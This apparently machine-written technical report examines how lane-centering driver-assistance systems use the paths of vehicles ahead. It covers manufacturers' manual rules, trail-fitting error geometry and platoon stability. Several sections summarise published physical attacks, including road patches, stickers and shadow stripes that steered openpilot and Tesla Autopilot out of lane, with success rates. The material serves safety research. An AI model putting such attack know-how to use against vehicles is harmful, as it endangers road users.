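# Using the paths of other vehicles to find the lane and to check road markings in driver assistance

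## What lane centering is and why other cars carry lane information

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla, General Motors, Honda, Toyota and Volvo sell cars with it. Engineers class it as Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full), which means the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

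Most lane-centering systems find the lane by detecting painted lines with a forward camera. But paint wears off, snow covers it, low sun washes it out and a truck can hide it, so many systems also use the positions of other vehicles as evidence of where the lane runs. Since at least 2019, researchers have shown that marks placed on a road can cause these systems to steer a car out of its lane. The path of the traffic ahead might help detect such false marks, because drivers mostly ignore them.

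The ego vehicle is the car whose assistance system is being discussed. The lead vehicle is the one directly ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, as estimated by the system.

### From camera image to steering wheel

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the usual design. The software crops the camera image to the road surface and passes it to a neural network, which marks points along the left and right lane lines. Lines change little from one image to the next, so many networks also carry information forward from earlier images. A fitting routine then turns the points into two smooth curves. With d for distance ahead of the car and y for sideways position, each line becomes a polynomial:

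y(d) = a₀ + a₁d + a₂d² + …

The routine finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared distances to the detected points. Roughly, a₀ is how far to the side the line lies, a₁ is its direction relative to the car, and a₂ reflects the curvature, or how sharply the road bends (one divided by the radius of the bend).

The target path is the average of the two curves:

y_path(d) = ½ [y_left(d) + y_right(d)]

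If one detected line is wrong by a meter, the target path moves by half a meter. If both lines are wrong by a meter in the same direction, the path moves by the full meter.

A controller next calculates the steering angle that best follows this path, given the car's speed and physical limits. The system then caps how fast the steering can change. In the production system that Sato and colleagues examined, the cap was 0.25° per 10-millisecond control step. About five steps pass before the next camera image arrives, so one bad image can change the steering by at most 1.25°, which displaces the car by up to 0.3 mm at 45 mph. A single bad image is therefore harmless, and an error has to persist in the same direction over many consecutive images to push a car out of its lane.

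### What a vehicle ahead reveals

The driver of the lead vehicle has usually looked at the road and chosen to stay in the lane, so the vehicle's path shows where a human judged the lane to be, on road the ego vehicle will reach a second or two later. The path can still be measured in conditions where a line detector fails, because a car is large and stands above the snow, and radar can measure its distance in any light. Most cars with lane centering already track the vehicle ahead to keep their distance from it, so they can get this information with little extra effort.

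Another car's path is only rough evidence of where the lane is, because drivers wander within the lane, cut corners, change lanes and take exits. The evidence is also weaker when the lead vehicle is running the same lane-centering software, since the same road markings could mislead both cars.

In this report, a traffic cue is evidence about the lane drawn from where other vehicles are or have driven. Engineers can use traffic cues in three ways, and the differences between them matter a good deal for safety.

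The simplest use of other vehicles' paths is to replace lane lines when the camera finds none. The software then steers along the lead vehicle's trail, the stored sequence of that vehicle's past positions. A rule that uses traffic cues only in this situation is a fallback rule. It helps when snow hides the lines, but it doesn't protect against false paint, because the camera detects the paint as a line and the software then ignores the trail.

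Traffic can also help check lines that the camera does detect. In a consistency check, the software estimates the lane once from paint and once from the trails of other vehicles, and raises an alarm when the two estimates differ by more than their errors explain. How the car should respond is a separate decision. It might warn the driver, slow down, or override the painted line and steer by the traffic.

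The remaining use involves no explicit rule. A learned path planner is a neural network that outputs the path to drive directly from camera images. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes such networks as already available to consumers in Tesla's FSD Supervised. The images show other vehicles as well as lane markings, so the network may have learned in training to follow those vehicles, although nobody labeled them as lane evidence or specified how much weight to give them.

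### Forged markings

A forged marking is paint, a sticker or a patterned patch that someone places on the road to make a system detect a lane that doesn't exist or get the shape of a real lane wrong. Researchers have produced similar effects without touching the road surface. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists examples that use shadows, and others that project lanes from drones or digital billboards.

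The best-known early case is Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, put stickers on a road and found that Autopilot steered the car into the oncoming lane. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that the lab used three stickers and a Model S 75. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the wheel or brakes and should be prepared to do so.

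That reply depends on time, which the Dirty Road Patch study was designed to measure. Sato and colleagues presented the study at USENIX Security in August 2021. Their forged marking was a patch that looked like an ordinary road repair with dirt on it. It left the real lane lines visible but bent the lines that the neural network detected. They attacked openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners can add to many existing cars.

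Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the edge of its lane before an average driver could react. A car of width C in the center of a lane of width L has (L − C)/2 of room on each side. For a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, the required lateral deviation (sideways distance from where the car should be) was therefore 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a narrower local road. The researchers set the reaction time at 2.5 seconds, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers that allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it.

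The 2.5-second figure is a debatable assumption about how quickly drivers react. It describes braking in ordinary driving, and the researchers applied it to grabbing the wheel while the car is steering itself. They argued that real drivers would be slower because people come to rely on the automation. That seems likely, though a driver with both hands on the wheel might well be quicker.

The main experiment used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half from highways and half from local roads. The researchers tried to push the car left and, separately, right in each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios. They digitally inserted the patch into the images and used a model of the car's motion to calculate what the camera would have recorded as the car began to drift. They tested three versions of the patch, from faint to conspicuous. The faintest succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%), and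 the other two succeeded in all of them. Successful attempts took an average of 0.886 to 0.903 seconds, depending on the version.

At the image rate implied by the steering figures above, 0.9 seconds is about 18 camera images. A consistency check that compared the road markings with the paths of other vehicles only after the car moved would have very little time left.

The researchers also tested straight white lines drawn in the same area, which did much worse than the patch. They tried every combination of start and end points and kept the most successful. Over 12 m of road, the lines succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios and the patch in 66.25%. Over 36 m, the lines succeeded in 53.75% and the patch in 100%. So a short false line beside good real ones was a weak attack on this system. Sato and colleagues point out that Keen Lab's stickers, by contrast, were on a stretch of road without lane lines.

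In a companion workshop paper, *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, Sato, Shen and colleagues tested whether drivers would notice the patches. They showed 100 online participants the view from the driver's seat and asked whether they would take over. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 20% said yes, even for the most conspicuous patch. For the two fainter patches, fewer than 15% said yes, about the same as for a clean repair patch with no pattern.

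The researchers then tested for crashes in a driving simulator, where openpilot v0.6.6 hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 different starting positions. They also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph toward cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a rarely used dead-end road. For the attack, they fed the patch's recorded effect directly into the lane detector's output instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

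In the ten Camry trials, automatic emergency braking never engaged, and forward collision warning sounded in five, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Lane departure warning never sounded because it used the same lane line detector as the steering. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate sources wrong in the same way. A useful check on painted markings therefore needs a different source of information.

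Sato and colleagues suggested checking the camera against lidar (a laser scanner that can detect paint by its reflection) or a detailed prebuilt map. They judged lidar too expensive for most private cars at the time and maps costly to keep up to date. They also warned that a map would sometimes disagree with the camera on roads no one had tampered with, causing false alarms. Using the paths of other vehicles avoids most of the cost but still causes false alarms. Their study could not have tested this method because they chose free-flow driving, with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead.

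### Newer tests, 2024 to 2026

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Openpilot, v0.9.7, in which neural networks plan the car's path directly from camera images, without separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. The success rates from 2021 are for an older design, so they are weak evidence of how often the same patch would work now.

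*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) reports the closest thing to a current road test. The false lines were stripes of sunlight inside a shadow. The test car was a 2022 Honda Civic with a Comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, using v0.9.5 of the software. The system first detected the real lines correctly, then mistook one bright stripe for a line, then the other, and steered between the two into cardboard barriers. Unlike the Camry trials, this test included every step from real light on real ground to the car's steering. But the setting made the attack easier, because the two real lines were only 1.6 m apart, less than the width of the car and under half that of a normal highway lane.

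In the same study's simulations, only a pair of false stripes, which together made a complete false lane, pulled the car off course. Openpilot also accepted a single false stripe as a line, but as the car moved on, the system went back to following the curb or the remaining real line. A lead vehicle might provide similar correcting evidence when both lines are false. The study also tested tracking the lane over time with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction from past images with each new measurement. The filter blocked between 58.5% and 68.0% of the false lines, depending on the lane detector.

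Chen and colleagues included traffic in all six of their simulated situations, with the ego vehicle approaching a lead vehicle at 50 mph. Without intervention from a driver or emergency braking, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in every run with a steering attack. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48.33% of these accidents, and one who reacted after 1 second prevented 77.5%. Emergency braking with its own independent sensor prevented 40.83%. This benefit was largely incidental, because the car was accelerating toward the lead vehicle and the brakes stopped it before it could leave the lane.

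This experiment by Chen and colleagues cannot rule out that a lead vehicle helps with steering. They altered the network's curvature output by an amount taken from earlier work, rather than showing the network a forged marking, so anything it might have learned from the lead vehicle could not affect the result.

Lane centering can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with the road. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of shadows, reflections, tire marks and road damage. In simulation, road damage pushed openpilot more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames, a result already reported in *LanEvil* (2024), an earlier version of the work. Road damage lowered the accuracy of stand-alone lane detectors by only 2.59 percentage points on average.

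Large detection errors can also have no effect on driving, so the car's path is a more reliable measure than detection accuracy. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect once tracking, planning and control were running.

None of the forged-marking experiments tested a working system with false paint in view of the camera and a lead vehicle keeping to the true lane, which is the case where a traffic cue could help. If a line bends toward a barrier and several cars in succession have driven straight past it, the system should clearly follow the cars. But if the line marks a new lane through roadworks, and the lead driver has missed it or is heading for an exit, following the car ahead is a mistake. In both cases the line and the path of the traffic disagree, and the software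 has perhaps a second to act. Engineers have to decide when the system may follow traffic instead of the markings.

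## When production systems steer by the vehicle ahead

Carmakers have already decided when their cars should steer by the vehicle ahead, and they publish part of that decision in their owner's manuals. A manual lists the conditions under which assisted steering works, and for many cars one of them is the presence of a vehicle ahead. The conditions differ between makers, and sometimes between two models from the same maker. Usually, the system uses traffic in place of lane lines that the camera can't find.

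### Traffic as a substitute for missing lines

The 2024 Mazda CX-30 is a clear example. According to Mazda's *Cruising & Traffic Support (CTS)*, the car follows the lane lines when it detects them and otherwise follows the path of the vehicle ahead. To steer by lines, it must be near the middle of the lane and clearly detect a line on each side. To steer by a vehicle, it must clearly detect one ahead and be traveling below about 56 km/h (35 mph). The dashboard shows a different picture in each mode, so the driver can tell which one is active.

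Kia's *Lane Following Assist*, as described in a 2027 manual, has a similar rule. It steers from 0 to 200 km/h when it detects both lines, and from 0 to 75 km/h when it detects only a preceding vehicle. Kia adds in parentheses that the second case applies if the system loses the lane while steering by both lines. Read literally, this means the system must start with both lines and may then follow another vehicle. Kia gives no reason, but this would be a sensible precaution, because the last good view of the lines would show which vehicle is in the lane.

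Tesla's version is less clearly defined. Tesla's *Assisted Steer* states that the function "may determine the driving lane based on a vehicle you are following" if it can't detect lane markings. The word "may" leaves open how often this happens and what other conditions must be met. The same sentence appears in Tesla's *Autosteer*, the manual page under the function's older name. The driver can switch the function on at any speed, even from a standstill, if there is a vehicle at least 150 cm ahead. Without a vehicle ahead, the car must usually be travelling at least 30 km/h. These rules apply to Assisted Steer, not to FSD Supervised, the learned path planner mentioned earlier.

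Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)*, part of the Safety Sense 3.0 package, uses the path of "preceding and surrounding vehicles" when the lane lines are hard to see or not visible at all. This means that cars in neighboring lanes can contribute, and that LTA can use other vehicles' paths while the lines are still faintly visible. Toyota warns that the car may follow another vehicle out of its lane.

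The rule may have changed in the next generation. In a February 2026 overview of Safety Sense 4.0, Toyota (2026) notes that Lane Tracing Assist activates only if the system detects lane markers. Toyota may have dropped steering by traffic alone, it may require lines only at the start, as Kia seems to, or it may have shortened the rule for the footnote.

Mercedes-Benz allowed the highest speeds. According to its 2016 manual, Steering Pilot had an overall limit of 210 km/h and could use the vehicle ahead as its reference up to 130 km/h when it found no lane markings. A company spokesman told the technology site Digital Trends, for its article on the 2017 E-Class, that the system could take "surrounding vehicles and parallel structures" into account where lines were unclear or missing, such as in a construction zone. He gave no speed for this, and the manual's 130 km/h figure applies only to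 the vehicle ahead.

Makers seem to have designed these rules mainly for traffic jams, though snow is the obvious reason to follow another car. Toyota gives a jam as its example of when lines are hard to see. In a jam, the car ahead is so close that it hides much of the paint from the camera but is also easy to track. Mazda tells CX-30 drivers not to use the system on snow-covered roads, or in rain, fog or snow.

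### Speed limits on following

Several makers allow steering by the vehicle ahead only at low speed. BMW's handbook for the 3 Series (2020) requires lines on both sides above 70 km/h. Below that speed, either the lines or a vehicle in front is enough. Mazda's *How to Use the Cruising & Traffic Support (CTS)* repeats the 56 km/h limit for the 2026 CX-90, but the version for the 2026 CX-5 accepts a clearly detected vehicle ahead without stating a separate speed limit.

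| System | Highest speed for steering assistance | Highest speed when steering by a vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mazda CX-30, 2024 | 145 km/h | about 56 km/h |
| Mazda CX-5, 2026 | 145 km/h | no separate limit stated |
| BMW 3 Series, 2020 | 210 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Kia, 2027 manual | 200 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Mercedes-Benz Steering Pilot, 2016 | 210 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Tesla Assisted Steer | 140 km/h | no separate limit stated |

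The makers do not explain these limits, but the geometry suggests a reason. Suppose the system misjudges the curvature of the lane by κ, because the driver ahead is cutting a corner or drifting. After t seconds at speed v, the car is off its proper path by roughly

y = ½ κ v² t²

The error grows with the square of the speed. If κ = 0.001 per meter, the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the car is 0.12 m off after one second at 56 km/h. At 130 km/h it is 0.65 m off, which is most of the 0.735 m a RAV4 has on each side in a highway lane.

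Steering by the vehicle ahead is also less necessary at higher speeds, because drivers leave longer gaps and the camera sees more of the road surface. The CX-30's shortest following distance is about 25 m at 80 km/h, and it shrinks as the car slows.

### Lines and vehicles used together

Subaru's Touring Assist went on sale in Japan in 2017 for use on expressways at up to about 120 km/h. It judges distance with a pair of cameras. According to Subaru (2017), the system uses lane markings and preceding vehicles at the same time. In a traffic jam, where short gaps between vehicles hide the markings, it recognizes the vehicle ahead and uses it to help steer. On congested roads and curves where the markings are partly hidden, it combines the two. With no vehicle in front, it uses the markings alone.

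On a congested road, this differs from a fallback rule because the vehicle ahead can influence the steering while the cameras still see some lane markings. Subaru has kept the feature in some form. The Forester page from Subaru's distributor in Qatar lists "Preceding Vehicle Adaptive Steering Control" alongside lane centering.

Mercedes-Benz also moved toward this kind of wording in a later manual for Active Steering Assist, which describes a system that orients itself by the markings it detects and, depending on speed, uses vehicles ahead as a reference. The description does not mention any need for the markings to disappear first. In another edition, Mercedes-Benz goes further and writes that in some countries the system can orient itself to the surrounding traffic at lower speeds and guide the car away from the center of a lane.

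That sentence is the best evidence in any of these manuals that traffic can move a car off the path its lane lines would give. A car can hardly leave the center of a lane on purpose without some estimate of where the center is. If the lines are in view at the time, the system is overriding them in response to traffic, but Mercedes-Benz doesn't say whether they are.

### Systems that need both

Some systems switch off unless they detect both lane markings and a vehicle ahead. Nissan's system in the 2025 Qashqai always needs clear lane markings on both sides, and below 60 km/h it also needs a vehicle ahead. In the 2023 Leaf, that speed is 50 km/h. BMW's Assisted Driving Plus, a traffic-jam function that does the steering for the driver, needs lane markings, a vehicle ahead and a speed under about 60 km/h. It also uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the traffic.

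Drive Pilot, from Mercedes-Benz, is the most demanding case. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. According to the manual for the version limited to 60 km/h, it is unavailable on road sections without lane markings and in darkness, tunnels, roadworks or rain. It is also unavailable when the car finds no suitable vehicle in front, for example because the nearest one is too far away or too wide. Mercedes-Benz adds that some countries do not permit Drive Pilot and that the approved road network changes continuously.

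A system may require a vehicle ahead without steering by it. Nissan lists a vehicle ahead only as a condition for the steering to operate. Mercedes-Benz writes that Drive Pilot follows a suitable vehicle in heavy traffic, but gives details only about speed and distance. The vehicle might serve mainly as evidence that the road ahead is clear and that traffic is moving slowly.

### How each rule responds to a forged marking

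Under a pure fallback rule like Mazda's, a forged marking stops the system from using the paths of other vehicles, because the camera detects the marking as a line. Ten vehicles in a row could drive straight past it without affecting the steering.

On an unmarked road, the rule could even make matters worse. A car in a slow queue might be correctly following the vehicle ahead when its camera detects a convincing pair of false lines that someone has put down. The car would then stop following the vehicle and follow the false lines instead. Tencent Keen Security Lab placed its stickers on a stretch without lane lines, which is the kind of road where this could happen. Nobody has demonstrated such a switch on a production car, but it follows directly from the rule as Mazda words it.

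The other operating conditions offer some protection. Mazda requires a line on each side, so a single false line on a bare road should not trigger the switch. Toyota requires a lane about 3 to 4 m wide, which would exclude a false lane as narrow as the 1.6 m one in the openpilot shadow test. But a patch that bends both detected lines the same way leaves the width unchanged and passes the check. If the check fails, the system wouldn't follow the traffic instead. It may cancel the steering for a while, possibly with a buzzer, and the driver has to take over.

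Speed limits the protection further. Chen and colleagues ran their simulated attacks at 50 mph (80 km/h), a speed at which the 2024 CX-30, the 3 Series and the 2027 Kia could not have steered by the vehicle ahead, even with no lane lines visible.

Requiring both lines and a vehicle ahead does not by itself protect against forged markings, because a forged marking and an ordinary car in front meet the requirement and the system keeps steering. But the requirement does ensure that there is a vehicle to compare with the lines whenever the function is on, so an engineer could add a consistency check without having to handle empty roads. Nissan, BMW and Mercedes-Benz do not describe such a check in these manuals.

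A blended system like Subaru's has the best chance of resisting misleading road markings, because the path of a vehicle ahead that is in the real lane could shift the estimate back toward that lane. The size of the correction depends on how much weight the software gives each source, which Subaru has not published.

### What manuals leave out

Owner's manuals describe when drivers can expect steering assistance, but not how the software weighs its evidence, how much confidence it requires before accepting a line, or what it does when the lines and the paths of other vehicles conflict. A system described as following the vehicle ahead only when it finds no lane markings might still compare the two internally, and one described as using lane markings "and/or" the vehicle ahead might apply a strict order of preference.

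Kia describes the conditions for steering differently across its manuals, so a single phrase is weak evidence of how the system works. In a 2024 version of the page, Kia allows steering below 200 km/h with "the vehicle ahead and/or both lane markings". In a 2026 version for another model, Kia requires a vehicle ahead or lane markings below 180 km/h. Neither version gives the separate 75 km/h limit of the 2027 manual. Kia may have changed the software, the models may differ, or one manual may be more carefully written.

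Mercedes-Benz's public reply to a US regulator leaves it unclear how the company's steering system uses other traffic. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was investigating Tesla crashes at emergency scenes and asked other carmakers about their own systems for comparison. Mercedes-Benz (2021) replied that Active Steering Assist can use surrounding traffic as a reference at lower speeds, but wrote two pages later that the system deactivates if clear lane markings become unavailable. Both statements could be true if traffic only supplements the lines in cars sold in the US, or if the second statement applies only at higher speeds. The company asked for confidential treatment of its business information, and the public copy omits its answer on how strongly the system can steer.

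### Lane centering in real traffic jams

Makers expect these rules to matter in traffic jams, which AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) examined directly. AAA, the American motorists' association, drove five 2024-model vehicles on Los Angeles highways over five days in October 2024. The Honda Accord, Mazda CX-30 and Volkswagen Atlas required the driver's hands on the wheel, while the Ford F-150 and Lexus RX 450h+ allowed hands-off driving on highways that their makers had mapped. All five covered the same routes at the same times, and AAA rotated the drivers because people differ in what they tolerate.

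The cars covered 1,708 miles in about 81 hours, averaging 21 mph. Drivers recorded 151 cases of inadequate lane centering, or one every 11.3 miles, and they took over in 73% of them. The cases ranged from driving off-center to steering out of the lane toward other vehicles. Only poor responses to cars cutting in were more common, with 199 cases.

AAA suggests that nearby vehicles may have contributed by making the lane markers less visible. This is plausible, since Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* lists markings hidden by a vehicle among the system's limitations, and Tesla warns that driving very close behind another vehicle can block the camera's view. AAA set four of the five cars to their shortest following distance to discourage other drivers from cutting in, which would have made the markers even harder to see.

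Following the vehicle ahead could also have caused some of these errors, if that vehicle was wandering or changing lanes. The CX-30 averaged 21 mph, well within the speed range where Mazda allows vehicle-following. But AAA did not isolate this cause, and its count combines cars that lost the lines, cars that misread them and cars that may have followed another vehicle's path.

Hands-on cars had a lane-centering problem every 8.4 miles, compared with every 22.9 miles for hands-off cars. This difference fits AAA's suggestion, since a car can use a stored map to locate the lane even when traffic hides the paint. But the difference doesn't confirm the suggestion either, because the hands-off cars may also have had better cameras and software.

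AAA may already have some of the evidence needed to separate the causes, because it filmed each car's instrument cluster throughout. The CX-30 displays one picture when it steers by lines and another when it steers by the vehicle ahead, so sorting its errors by picture would show how often it was following a vehicle when it went wrong. AAA also found that cars often misidentified the lead vehicle, which can cause a car steering by traffic to follow a vehicle in the wrong lane.

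## Turning tracked vehicles into a lane estimate

University researchers and parts suppliers have published methods for estimating the lane from the movements of a vehicle ahead, and most follow the same steps. The software measures the other vehicle's position, corrects for the ego vehicle's own movement and stores the result as a trail. It then fits a curve to the trail and works out where the lane center lies relative to that curve. Each step adds some error, and the total error limits how well the trail can be used to check a suspicious lane line.

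### Building a trail

Radars and laser scanners measure at least two things about an object, its range r (how far away it is) and its bearing ψ (the angle between the object and straight ahead), as Lundquist, Schön and Gustafsson explain in *Situational awareness and road prediction for trajectory control applications*. With x pointing ahead of the car and y to its left, these give the vehicle's position:

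x = r cos ψ, y = r sin ψ

A single position reveals little about the lane. The software needs the positions from the last second or two as well, but the ego vehicle has moved since it recorded them. Suppose that during a short interval Δt the car travels at speed v and turns at a yaw rate ω, the rate at which its heading changes. A stored point (x, y) then has new coordinates as seen from the car:

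x′ = (x − vΔt) cos(ωΔt) + y sin(ωΔt)

y′ = −(x − vΔt) sin(ωΔt) + y cos(ωΔt)

The car gets v from its wheel-speed sensors and ω from a gyroscope. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a bend with a radius of 500 m, the car turns about 2.3° every second, so a fixed point 30 m ahead appears from the car to move sideways at about 1.2 m/s. If the software didn't correct for this, the car's own turning would look like movement by the other vehicle.

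*Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (Abramov, Bayer and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete version built at the German supplier Continental. At each step, the software moves all stored points into the car's current frame of reference and deletes those more than 5 m behind the car. It uses another vehicle only if at least one radar measurement and one camera measurement confirm that the vehicle exists.

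The next step is to fit a curve. Engineers often choose a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes steadily with distance, because road builders use the same shape to join straights to bends. It lets a driver turn the wheel smoothly. For small changes of direction, a cubic polynomial is a close approximation:

y(x) = y₀ + θ₀x + c₀x²/2 + c₁x³/6

The first three terms give the offset, direction and curvature. They have the same meaning in the polynomial that a camera system fits to painted lines, so software can compare the two estimates term by term. The last coefficient, c₁, is the rate at which curvature changes along the road.

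In a companion paper, *A Flexible Modeling Approach for Robust Multi-Lane Road Estimation*, Abramov, Bayer and colleagues (2017) note that straight lines and parabolas resist noise but fit only some roads, and that a single clothoid often fails in construction zones and at junctions and ramps. They instead use a spline, several polynomials joined end to end, which can follow almost any shape but is more easily distorted by bad measurements. This distortion matters because a trail is short. With a 30 m gap, only the 30 m of trail between the two cars is useful, and over that distance a bend with a 500 m radius bulges only 0.225 m from a straight line. A flexible curve could easily show a bend of that size where there is only measurement noise.

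The fitted curve shows where the other vehicle went, which may not be the middle of its lane. Abramov and colleagues assume in the GraphSLAM paper that drivers keep near the middle. Their software places a possible lane edge half a lane width to each side of the tracked vehicle. It takes the lane width from the camera if possible and otherwise uses 3.5 m, the most common width on German highways. It also gives these edges more uncertainty than the vehicle's measured position, because drivers vary in where they drive in the lane.

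Software could instead measure the lead vehicle's offset from the lane center while the lines are visible, and subtract that offset once they disappear. Kia appears to require both lines to be in view before steering begins, which would allow this measurement, although Kia doesn't mention using the method. It would correct for a driver who always keeps a little to the left, but not for one who starts to drift after the lines disappear.

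### Steering at the vehicle or along its trail

A simpler system could do without the trail and steer toward the lead vehicle's current position. On a straight road that works well. In a bend, the straight line between the two cars cuts across the inside of the lane. For a gap d and a bend of radius R, the greatest distance between that line and the lane center is about

d²/8R

For a radius of 500 m, this is 0.225 m at a gap of 30 m and 0.9 m at 60 m. The second figure is more than the 0.735 m of space on each side of a RAV4 in a highway lane.

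This formula applies to a line drawn once. A car that keeps aiming at the vehicle ahead has a larger error, because in a steady bend it always points toward the inside. It settles onto a smaller circle of radius √(R² − d²), about d²/2R inside the lead vehicle's path. That is four times the earlier figure, or 0.9 m at a gap of 30 m.

Steering along an arc to the lead vehicle instead of a straight line can remove part of this error. The ego vehicle then takes the correct path through a bend of constant radius. But it still turns too early at the start of a bend, because the lead vehicle is already turning on road that the ego vehicle hasn't reached.

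Trail following avoids the problem because the car steers along the path the lead vehicle took, but the car then depends on old measurements. An error in bearing moves a stored point sideways by the range multiplied by the error in radians, so 0.3° becomes 0.05 m at 10 m and 0.31 m at 60 m. The software records each point when the lead vehicle passes it, so a long gap makes the whole trail less accurate. Fitting a curve through many points partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct the error from a sensor mounted at a slight angle, which shifts every point in the same direction.

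The correction for the car's own movement adds another error. If the gyroscope reads too high or too low by a constant amount b, the car's estimate of its own heading drifts, and a point that the car reaches t seconds after recording it has moved sideways by about

½bvt²

With a bias of 0.1° per second at 20 m/s, a point that is 3 seconds old is off by about 0.16 m. Halving the age of the point cuts the error to a quarter.

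The table compares these errors for a bend with a radius of 500 m and a speed of 20 m/s. The age of the trail is the gap divided by the speed.

| Gap | Straight line to lead vehicle | Constant re-aiming at lead vehicle | Trail: 0.3° bearing error | Trail: 0.1°/s yaw-rate bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.025 m | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | under 0.01 m |
| 30 m | 0.225 m | 0.90 m | 0.16 m | 0.04 m |
| 60 m | 0.90 m | 3.6 m | 0.31 m | 0.16 m |

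At 10 m, a typical gap in a traffic jam, even the crude method is off by only a few centimeters on this bend. At 60 m, the trail is clearly better, but its two errors could add up to 0.47 m, nearly two thirds of the RAV4's margin, before counting any mistakes by the lead driver. If makers have similar sensors, these errors are another good reason to limit vehicle-following to low speeds and short gaps.

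Trails also tolerate slow sensors. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026), in *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, point out that a follower doesn't need to know where the lead vehicle was at a given point along the road until it reaches that point itself. With a 30 m gap at 20 m/s, the software has 1.5 seconds to process each measurement. If a car instead steers toward the lead vehicle's current position, any delay directly affects its steering.

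### Errors along a chain of followers

If the lead vehicle is also following another vehicle's trail, its errors become part of the path that the ego vehicle copies. Engineers have studied this in platoons, which are lines of automated vehicles driving close together. They call a platoon laterally string stable if steering errors stay bounded as they pass from one vehicle to the next.

Let aᵢ be the distance by which vehicle i strays from the path it is trying to follow, and eᵢ its distance from the path that the whole platoon should take. The vehicle at the front follows the intended path, and each of the others follows the trail of the one before it. So

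eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ = a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵢ

If every vehicle strays by the same amount in the same direction, for instance because the road slopes sideways, the tenth vehicle is ten times as far off as the first. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error grows only with the square root of the number of vehicles.

Researchers disagree on how strict the definition of stability should be. *Lateral String Stability in Autonomous & Connected Vehicle Platoons* (2024) requires only that errors stay below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the platoon. Its controller uses information from the platoon's lead vehicle and the one directly ahead. It leaves out sideways speed because measurements of it are too noisy to steer by.

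Li and colleagues set a harder test, in which the total error over the whole route must shrink by at least a fixed proportion from each vehicle to the next. They proved that a follower using only its own sensors to record and follow a trail cannot guarantee this, however the engineer tunes the steering. Part of the reason is that a car has one steering input but two errors to correct, in sideways position and in heading. Some combination of the two errors always reaches the next vehicle at full size or larger. The guarantee also fails for sideways position alone.

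That proof assumes identical vehicles at constant speed. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026) dropped both assumptions in a follow-up, *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons*. They simulated 100 vehicles with different weights and tires on a winding 1,390 m road that banked by up to 5° in the bends. The steering software had no information about the banking. When each vehicle followed the trail of the one ahead, the largest error grew from 0.548 m at the front to 45.8 m at vehicle 100. When every vehicle received the intended path by radio, the largest error stayed between 0.54 and 0.57 m throughout the platoon. The researchers also had each vehicle pass on a record of its steering errors so that the next could correct for them in advance, which cut the error of vehicle 100 to 0.0466 m.

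An ordinary queue will not end up 45 m off the road, because the drivers would take over long before that. The simulated road was much harder than a highway, with bends as tight as 25 m in radius. The early error is still relevant to ordinary traffic, because the second vehicle would already be about 1.1 m off if errors add up as the formula suggests.

A human driver who can see the road stops errors from passing from car to car, because people steer by the lane as well as by the car in front. Errors should therefore build up only over an unbroken run of cars whose software is following trails. Such runs are probably rare today but become more likely as more cars have the function, and they would form in the conditions where it is most useful, such as a slow queue with the lines hidden. In a consistency check, five cars on the same path may therefore provide little more evidence than one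 if four of them are copying the first.

### Lead vehicles as evidence of curvature

A car can follow the trail of the vehicle ahead, or it can treat that vehicle as one more measurement of the road's shape, alongside the painted lines and the car's own movement. Lundquist and Schön built a filter that takes the second approach and tested it on public roads in Sweden, as described in their 2010 preprint *Joint Ego-Motion and Road Geometry Estimation*.

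Their filter describes the lane marking on the car's left as a curve:

y = l + x·tan δ + c₀x²/2

where l is the sideways distance from the car to the marking, δ the angle between the car and the road, and c₀ the curvature. A lead vehicle at distance x ahead should then appear at a sideways position of roughly

y_lead = l + x·tan δ + c₀x²/2 + l_T

where l_T is the lead vehicle's own distance from the marking. The filter predicts this position, compares it with the measured one, r sin ψ, and adjusts its estimates to reduce the difference.

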